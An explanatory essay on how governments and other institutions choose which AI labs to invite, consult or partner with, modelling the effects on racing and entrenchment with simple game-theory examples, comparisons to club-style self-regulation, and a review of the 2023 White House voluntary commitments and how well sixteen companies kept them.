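# How summits, advisory boards, voluntary commitments and partnerships single out AI labs, and what this does to competition among them

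## What outside institutions give AI labs

Governments, international bodies, churches, unions and charities choose which AI developers to invite to summits, whose advice to take, whose models to test and whose executives to appear beside. They can treat the same developer very differently. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that five days later France, as host of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, seated Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, next to President Emmanuel Macron at a working lunch for the leaders in Évian.

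France's invitation is an example of selective engagement, in which an outside institution chooses to invite, consult, test or partner with some AI developers and not others. An "outside institution" is any government, international body, church, union, charity or evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models) that does not build frontier AI. The US government did the reverse when its order singled out one lab for a restriction.

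When such an institution chooses a lab, the lab gains recognition, which consists of public standing and access. It can gain one without the other, since a ministry may consult it only in private, and a published list may name it without giving it anyone to contact. The executives at Évian got both. Behram (2026) observed in *The Company They Keep*, written for a research group at the University of Toronto, that the G7 had until recently treated such executives as subjects of regulation rather than partners in it. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, called their companies "quasi-diplomatic players".

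### The companies

Twelve developers recur in the cases from 2023 to 2026. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, builds Google's Gemini models. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud and office software and has invested billions in OpenAI. Amazon rents out computing power, builds some of its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone could download. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023.

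The other labs are smaller or Chinese. Mistral, a Paris company led by Arthur Mensch, is the best-known European developer. Canada's Cohere sells models to businesses and governments and bought the German startup Aleph Alpha in 2026 (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, unsettled American technology shares in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud group, develops the Qwen models. Zhipu, a Beijing startup, is the only Chinese company that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, names among the main developers that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

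A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and an incumbent is one that already holds a leading position in the market. Several incumbents also have their own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

### What changes hands

Institutions hand out four things: invitations to summits, seats on advisory boards, places on lists of signatories, and joint projects or appearances.

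A summit invitation gives a lab publicity and a chance to be heard by governments. At the G7 lunch, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape the rules for AI, and Altman proposed an international forum on testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Other guests came to find customers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Chan that the company's aim was "to expand our sovereign AI ecosystem partnerships", meaning deals for AI that a country or company can own and run itself. In return, a lab gives its executives' time and sometimes makes a promise. In Seoul, labs promised to write safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The guests at Évian made no binding commitments.

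Attending an AI summit is worth less than taking part in its main discussions. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at 100 for the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and at 600,000 for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first in the series that did not require an invitation. But Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official whom they cite, says civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the big companies' chief executives came.

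Advisory seats give labs less publicity but more information. Members learn early what officials worry about and can comment before anything is final. In return, the lab provides expert time, which officials often need. Industry's share of the seats can be large. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) puts it at half for the European Commission's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI. Reviewing a draft is a lighter version of the same role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, lists 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Cohere, but not Amazon, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. A published list doesn't show whether a missing company declined or was never asked.

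The influence that comes with this access is hard to measure, but people who work on AI policy think it is considerable. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts, mostly in the United States. The experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies officials discuss, as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and status in seven. Hosts gain status too. One interviewee thought that elected officials echo executives' views partly because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO", and another counted speaking engagements as a kind of gift, too small to fall under ethics rules.

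Companies can sometimes add themselves to a list of signatories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by "self-selected participants", and any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories make a promise and supply the paperwork to back it, and the benefits can include lighter scrutiny. The European Commission (2025) offered them a public listing, simpler compliance and enforcement that concentrates on whether they keep to the code. They also sit on a taskforce on how to apply the code, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, according to the European Commission. Chambers' *Introduction* to the code, a guide for lawyers, goes further and describes signatories as "good faith actors" with a year's grace from fines if they fall short.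 In 2026 the Commission advertised much the same advantages for a second code, on AI-generated content, in its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency*.

Joint projects with governments range from safety tests to discounts. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute help attack the model's safeguards. The governments got an early look at the model, and Anthropic got their findings. Anthropic also cited the testing in its own defence on 12 June, though the testing had not protected it from the order. The office of California's governor has promoted a "partnership" that gives state agencies and localities Claude at half price, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic gives up revenue but gains customers and the governor's endorsement.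 A good reputation may also help with hiring, in a field where labs compete for talent with ever-larger pay packages, but how much an invitation or a partnership adds is guesswork.

### Three claims about the effects

The most favourable claim is that recognition rewards real safety practice. If it does, hosts should look at safety before they send invitations, a lab that weakens its testing should lose its place, and a small careful company should sometimes be invited ahead of a large careless one. People close to the summits discuss other criteria. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing the core group of countries by such things as AI capability, expert talent and jurisdiction over the most advanced developers, then adding the leading labs because of their role in building advanced AI. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton,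 2026) likewise described the guests at Évian as coming from firms that are "world leaders in this field". Nationality evidently counted as well, since every G7 member had at least one developer there. The guests that Newsday (2026) lists include Mistral, Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia.

Velasco and colleagues say the summits have strengthened safety teams inside AI companies, which would be a real effect on practice. But their memo is, as they point out, a practical guide and not a research study, and two of its many authors work at Google DeepMind.

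Critics claim that recognition entrenches incumbents, giving them a lasting advantage over rivals and newcomers that doesn't come from a better product. If so, one would expect rules to match what the chosen labs already do, buyers to treat an official seat as an endorsement, and other companies to fall further behind than their products can explain. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practice written into regulation, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit at the public's expense.

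Only three of the 17 expert interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to training runs that cost a billion dollars. Another argued in early 2024 that AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not made a successful business of their products. That argument is much weaker now, because a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026, according to Kahn.

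Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them published around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They counted the kinds of influence journalists report, so their results cannot show that a seat at a summit gave anyone a lasting advantage. They say they do not measure the extent of capture or its causes. The count also relies heavily on judgement, since the two readers of each article initially agreed in full on only 21 of the 100.

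The remaining claim is about racing, which means cutting time or money spent on safety in order to reach a capability before competitors. Speed alone does not count as racing, since a lab may be fast because it has more computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual mechanism. One company cuts back its safety testing, the others do the same to keep up, and all of them end up doing less safety work than they would like while holding roughly the same positions as before. The labs know this, and OpenAI warns in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

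If hosts reward caution, labs that want an invitation could test for longer and hold back risky releases, but they could hurry if hosts reward capability instead. Labs that hosts pass over may also cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for that fear. People in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. Trailing in a game is very different from being passed over by a host, so I would treat the result only as a reason to watch the excluded labs.

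### Selection effects and incentive effects

If the labs invited to summits turn out to have better safety records than the rest, that would not show that the invitations made them safer. The summits may have invited labs that were already safer, just as a selective school's students may do well because it admitted strong students.

England's grammar schools admit pupils by entrance exam. *Differences in exam performance between pupils attending selective and non-selective schools* (Smith-Woolley, Pingault and colleagues, 2018) examines the exam results of 4,814 pupils at age 16. Those at grammar schools scored about a whole grade higher on average than those at non-selective state schools. The type of school accounted for 7% of the variation in results across grammar, private and non-selective schools, but for less than 1% once the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier achievement, ability,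 family background and a genetic score linked to years of education. Most of the gap therefore existed before the pupils started at these schools.

A selection effect occurs among labs when the chosen ones look safer because institutions picked safer labs, or because safer labs came forward. An incentive effect occurs when labs change their behaviour, becoming safer or less safe, because recognition is on offer. Schools can have an incentive effect too, since a child who studies hard for the entrance exam has learned something whether or not she gets in.

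Economists can separate a school's effect on its pupils from its selection of strong ones by comparing pupils just above the admission cutoff with pupils just below it, who are nearly identical except that only the higher scorers get a place. Education Next's *Evidence on New York City and Boston Exam Schools* reports that studies of New York's selective schools using this method found no effect on college attendance or graduation. Nobody can do this for AI summits, which have no cutoff score and only a dozen or so serious candidates. Even a perfect cutoff comparison would miss part of any incentive effect, since labs on both sides of the cutoff might have improved in the hope of getting in.

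*From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and that the commitments made there drew on them. Signing the commitments therefore cannot have caused those frameworks, though the approaching summit might have led Google DeepMind to publish its framework sooner, since it did so only days before. Signing could have given companies that wrote their first frameworks after the summit an incentive to do so.

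### Timeline

Some companies appear in nearly all of these cases. The White House commitments came first, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 companies that had accepted them by September 2023. The summit series moves to Geneva in 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House's voluntary commitments; eight more follow in September |
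| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park |
| April 2024 | The US Department of Homeland Security appoints an AI advisory board that includes the heads of several labs |
| May 2024 | Developers promise safety frameworks at the Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
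| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI; the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announces a training academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi; President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
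| June 2026 | The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifts the restriction within three weeks; AI executives join the G7 leaders for lunch in Évian |

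## How recognition could change a lab's choices

An invitation can make a lab safer only if it changes what the lab gains by being careful. Whether it does depends on which labs qualify for an invitation, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

### Two labs in a race

Two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profit from being first to sell a new kind of model. Each lab chooses to be Careful or Fast. Being Careful costs a lab 5 in testing and delay. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a Fast lab beats a Careful one 70% of the time. A Fast winner causes an accident 20% of the time, and an accident costs each lab 100 because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry.

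Two Careful labs can each expect half the prize minus 5 for taking care, which is 45. Two Fast labs can each expect half the prize minus a 20% chance of losing 100, which is 30. When a Fast lab competes with a Careful one, the Fast lab wins 70% of the time and then has a 20% chance of an accident, so the risk of an accident lowers each lab's expected payoff by 14. The Fast lab can therefore expect 70 − 14 = 56, and the Careful lab 30 − 5 − 14 = 11.

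| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A Careful lab expects | 45 | 11 |
| A Fast lab expects | 56 | 30 |

Going Fast gives a lab a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Against a Careful rival, the lab gains 20 from a better chance of winning and 5 from skipping precautions, but loses 14 in expected accidents, for a net gain of 11. Against a Fast rival, the net gain is 19, because most of the accident risk is already there and a second Fast lab adds only 6. Both labs therefore go Fast and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both were Careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of racing.

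### Who gets the recognition

Suppose a government now offers recognition, and the publicity and access are worth 20 to a lab. The next table shows how much a lab gains by switching from Careful to Fast under different rules. A negative number means the lab does better by staying Careful.

| Who gets recognition worth 20 | Gain from going Fast against a Careful rival | Gain from going Fast against a Fast rival |
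|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 19 |
| Careful labs only | −9 | −1 |
| Careful labs, and half of Fast labs by mistake | 1 | 9 |
| Every large lab | 11 | 19 |
| The winner of the race | 15 | 23 |

If only Careful labs qualify, a value of 11 is enough to make mutual care stable, meaning that neither lab gains by switching alone. Between 11 and 19, a lab that expects its rival to be Fast will still go Fast, so mutual care depends heavily on each lab trusting the other to be Careful. At 19 or above, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

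This assumes that hosts can tell Careful labs from Fast ones. Hosts that cannot do this well have to offer labs much more. If they catch a Fast lab only half the time, that lab keeps half the value of recognition on average, and the thresholds double to 22 and 38. If they also turn away one Careful lab in ten, the thresholds rise to 27.5 and 47.5.

Recognizing every large lab doesn't change their choices, because it adds the same 20 to every outcome. The labs will welcome it and may well attend summits and sign commitments, but they have no new reason to be careful. Recognizing only the winner makes matters worse because it raises the prize from 100 to 120. Two Careful labs then expect 55 each, while a lab that goes Fast against a Careful rival expects 70. A host that invites whichever lab has the most capable model adds to the prize in this way, even if everyone at the summit talks about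 safety.

The thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If Fast winners caused accidents less than 5% of the time, two Fast labs would do better than two Careful ones, and the labs would have no dilemma. If they caused accidents about 36% of the time or more, two Careful labs would both stay Careful without any recognition. The example also counts only the labs' own losses, so the public may want care even where both labs would rather be Fast. It leaves out newcomers, partial care, and labs that value care for its own sake. Recognition in the example is a reward that doesn't help a lab win later races, but real access to officials or government customers might. The labs would then no longer be equal, and entrenchment could begin.

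### Larger models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. (An accident in the two-lab example is harsher on the loser, who ends up at −100.) Teams also differ from the two labs in how much they mind losing. Enmity, e, measures this from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

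When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is its safety level and e is enmity. But since it wins one time in n, where n is the number of teams, it also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears.

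Enmity is probably what hosts can influence most. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce it. In the two-lab example, the nearest equivalent to enmity is the gap between winning and losing, which widens when recognition is reserved for the winner. If the loser kept enough business to shrink that gap from 100 to 45, mutual care would be stable even without recognition.

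In the model, risk also rises when teams know more about capabilities. For the two teams above, it rises from 50% to 67% once each knows its own capability. A meeting at which labs compare their latest models might therefore increase risk, though this result doesn't cover sharing safety methods, which the model leaves out. Risk usually falls when there are fewer teams, so if recognition entrenched a few incumbents and drove other labs out, it could make the race safer but the market less competitive.

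*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines rewards and sanctions. In its model, developers meet in pairs, race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe developers skip the cost of precautions and move faster, but they risk losing everything in a disaster. If they move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe developers take over, even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Below that range taking risks is better for the group, and above it safety spreads unaided. Developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but they make no difference in this race.

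Developers in the model can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up, but either action also slows the developer that takes it. Within the dilemma range, punishment generally reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver substantially and sped up the recipient by much more, for example when the giver lost 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gained 3. Reward is weaker partly because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any outperform those who give them, so rewarders stay rare. A government that hands out recognition avoids this problem because it isn't in the race. However, strong punishment also suppressed useful risk-taking where disasters were unlikely. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is.

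*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a later model that also lets two developers promise each other, before racing, to act safely. The promise holds only if both make it, and the partner or an outside institution then slows down anyone who breaks it. Developers who refuse to promise can take risks without penalty, but the others then act unsafely towards them too. When developers could make these promises, unsafe behaviour fell in the dilemma range but persisted where the risk was low and speed was useful.

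That result depends on the penalty. When punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival, some developers promised to be safe and raced anyway. The paper suggests damaging the public reputation of a developer that breaks its promise as one possible penalty. Summit hosts could do something similar by publicly withdrawing recognition from such a lab.

### Signals and clubs

A developer in these models can see when its rival has been unsafe, but a summit host often cannot. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling explains how outsiders can sort people by a quality they can't observe. A degree can show employers which applicants are able, even when the course taught them nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people.

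A written pledge that costs every lab 1 to sign fails this test, because a Fast lab will sign it as readily as a Careful one if recognition is worth 20. Suppose the host instead requires an outside audit that costs a Careful lab 4 and a Fast lab 25, since the Fast lab has to rush through the tests it skipped or hide that it skipped them. Only Careful labs will apply, and they keep 16 after paying for the audit, more than the 11 needed to make mutual care stable. But if recognition were worth more than 25, Fast labs would also pay for the audit, and passing it would no longer distinguish Careful labs.

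Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members mainly contribute by doing things the law does not require, such as cutting pollution further, and in return they share a good name that outsiders cannot use. A club needs standards and ways to enforce them, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and penalties. Strict standards make the name more valuable but put some firms off. A larger membership makes the club better known, up to a point, but if every firm joins, membership does little to identify the leaders. Recognising every large AI lab would create the same problem. Some programmes use grades instead. LEED, which certifies green buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum, and a summit host could grade labs in a similar way.

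Governments can offer members of voluntary programmes more than a good reputation. For example, Coglianese and Nash note that the US Environmental Protection Agency gave members of its Performance Track programme low priority for routine inspections. But their study of such programmes, *Government Clubs*, found that those with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which it attributes to how agencies design them.

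Some evidence suggests that a club with audits can change behaviour. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and meeting it and being audited can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that facilities that joined ISO 14001 complied with the law better than they otherwise would have. The analysis controlled for each facility's past compliance and tried to correct for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join, so this is evidence of an incentive effect as well as selection. They think that audits deter deliberate violations and that the management system catches accidental ones, but they did not test this directly.

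### Responsible Care

A club without audits can appeal most to the members it least wants, a problem economists call adverse selection. The American chemical industry provides a well-documented case.

The chemical industry's reputation worsened sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. The programme included over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, and companies assessed their own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". During the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

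King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level predicted by its size and line of business.

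Large firms and well-known firms were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad image. But firms that polluted more than others in the same business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that membership works as a kind of insurance, since a company in trouble can point to it as proof of good intentions. They also mention that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

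Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and business would predict. The gap was statistically significant in the simpler comparisons, but not when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is therefore weak, but there is no evidence in the data that it made them better. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and the trend was at least as strong outside the programme, so the fall in members' emissions doesn't show that the programme worked.

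The industry did change Responsible Care. In response to the criticism, it said it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

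AI labs could also use recognition as insurance. Suppose that belonging to a safety club reduces a lab's loss from an accident from 100 to 80. Two Careful labs gain nothing, because neither causes accidents. A lab that goes Fast against a Careful rival loses 2.8 less on average, which raises its gain from going Fast from 11 to 13.8. Recognizing every large lab would then be slightly harmful rather than useless.

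### Rules that cost rivals more

Labs that have officials' attention can also influence the rules. An incumbent can profit from a rule it must obey itself if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose an incumbent earns 90 a year and a newcomer earns 10. A new rule requires each of them to spend 8 a year on audits and paperwork. The newcomer's profit falls to 2, and since its staff and money could earn 5 elsewhere, it closes. The incumbent takes over its customers and now earns 90 + 10 − 8 = 92, up from 90. If the incumbent already does what the rule requires, it has no extra costs and earns 100. A milder rule that raised the incumbent's costs but left the newcomer in business would reduce the incumbent's profit, so the incumbent has a reason to prefer strict rules to moderate ones.

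The underlying worry is common in debates about AI regulation. Han and colleagues, for example, repeat the warning that heavy regulation hurts startups and can leave a few big companies dominant. But a rule that benefits the incumbent isn't necessarily a bad one. If the audits prevent serious accidents, the public may be better off with one audited company than with two unaudited ones. The rule is harder to defend if a cheaper version, or one that grew stricter as companies grew, would have prevented the same accidents and kept the newcomer in business.

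### What access is worth

It is hard to know how much real access is worth to a company, but share prices give some idea. In *All the president's friends*, Brown and Huang (2020) matched names in the Obama White House's published visitor logs to executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. They found 2,401 meetings with federal officials from 2009 to 2015. They then calculated abnormal returns, which are changes in a company's share price that movements in the wider market don't explain.

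According to Brown and Huang, abnormal returns averaged 0.38% over the 12 days from the day before a meeting to ten days after it. Companies that had given more to Obama's presidential campaign than to his opponent's gained 0.51%, and the others gained 0.27%. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reported that the average company in an earlier version of the study was worth about $36 billion, so a 0.38% gain would be about $137 million.

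Some evidence counts against the possibility that executives simply visit the White House when their companies are about to do well anyway. The earlier version of the paper, *All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2017), found no significant rise in share prices around cancelled visits. Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 also made access to the Obama White House worthless, and over the next three days shares in companies that had enjoyed such access did about 0.70% worse than shares in similar companies. The researchers allowed for donations, lobbying and government contracts, but investors may still have valued some of these companies less because they expected Trump's policies to hurt them. After meetings, companies also won more government contracts than comparable companies and seemed to get gentler treatment from regulators.

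Results from Brussels are more mixed. *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?* (Biguri and Stahl, 2024) studied 1,410 meetings between companies and European Commissioners from 2014 to 2019. American companies gained almost 0.7%, while European ones gained about 0.2%, which was not statistically different from zero. American companies that had met Commissioners were also around 30% more likely to get unconditional approval for a merger. Google had the most meetings, 55, and Facebook and Microsoft had 30 each.

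These gains are small next to the 11% of the prize that recognition had to be worth in the two-lab example. The comparison is crude, since a single meeting is less than a lasting partnership and a company's share price reflects much more than one race. A more important difference is that the Washington meetings went disproportionately to large companies, donors and heavy spenders on lobbying, and neither study examines whether the visitors were safer than their competitors. Share prices also reflect only what investors expect, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when the hosts at Évian chose their guests. According to ProMarket, the earlier version of the Washington study left out visits for meetings of the president's advisory boards, so it cannot measure the value of an advisory seat.

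## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic at the White House. By late July those four companies and three others had signed eight promises on AI safety, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* describes these as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. It is also the most thorough check on whether the companies kept them.

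### How the White House chose the companies

A senior official described the four guests at the May meeting as heads of companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" in a press call the evening before (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). The White House did not invite Meta. An official told CNN that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (reported in Fortune, 2023).

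Both explanations are based on technical and commercial leadership, and a lab could have qualified under either one without a safety team. The White House did ask for commitments in return, but only after it had chosen which companies to invite.

Officials told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern them. The office of Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed. The companies therefore helped write the commitments that others would later judge them by.

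Amazon, Meta and Inflection joined the original four for the announcement on 21 July. Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan had founded Inflection only the year before. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls all seven "leading" but gives no reason for adding these three. It also lists 20 governments that the administration had consulted. Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that month, but the companies were the ones on stage. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that executives should take part in the conversation but "should not be leading" it.

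Officials said in July that other companies were welcome to join. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did so on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nvidia designs chips, Palantir sells data analysis to governments and companies, Scale AI prepares training data, and Stability AI is best known for its image generator. Apple signed after launching its own AI features. Musk's xAI never appeared on a public list of signatories, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked it to sign, according to *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

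### What the companies promised

The companies promised to red-team their models before release, meaning that their own staff and outside experts would attack the models to find dangerous behaviour. They agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

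The commitments were loosely defined. For example, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that they do not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could release a model after finding something alarming in testing without clearly breaking its commitments.

There was also no one responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. A month before the announcement, a senior official had promised "appropriate methods" to make them do so, according to Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. On the day of the announcement, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had, but that it also needed legislation. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no standard for judging the companies, and the White House could not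 give a timeline for progress reports or outside checks. Axios also noted that the promises fell well short of several bills then in Congress and could serve as an excuse to delay them. If so, every AI company stood to benefit, including those that had not signed.

The White House changed one important term between the two rounds. In the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. As Fist (2023) observed, this left out new models that were only as good as GPT-4. A company some way behind OpenAI could have released a series of improved models without having to red-team any of them.

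Under that scope, a company like Cohere would have had to do almost nothing. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best model so far. Cohere's next flagship would be covered even if it were weaker than GPT-4. Both versions leave out models already on sale, and the September version also leaves out new models weaker than the company's best.

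The newcomers also got some softer wording. The September text adds that different companies have different responsibilities, and that red-teaming should cover biological, cyber and other listed dangers "where relevant" to the model. It also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts. Some of this was sensible for companies that sell business software, but it also made it harder to prove that a company had broken its commitments.

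### Scoring the companies

In their study, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. They checked whether each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by 31 December 2024, accepting only evidence the company had published itself, not leaks or press reports. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

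Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many of the disagreements arose because the promises were vague. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to have "protected children". The team gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. For example, Meta earned the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

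| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
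| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 36.7% or 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% or 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

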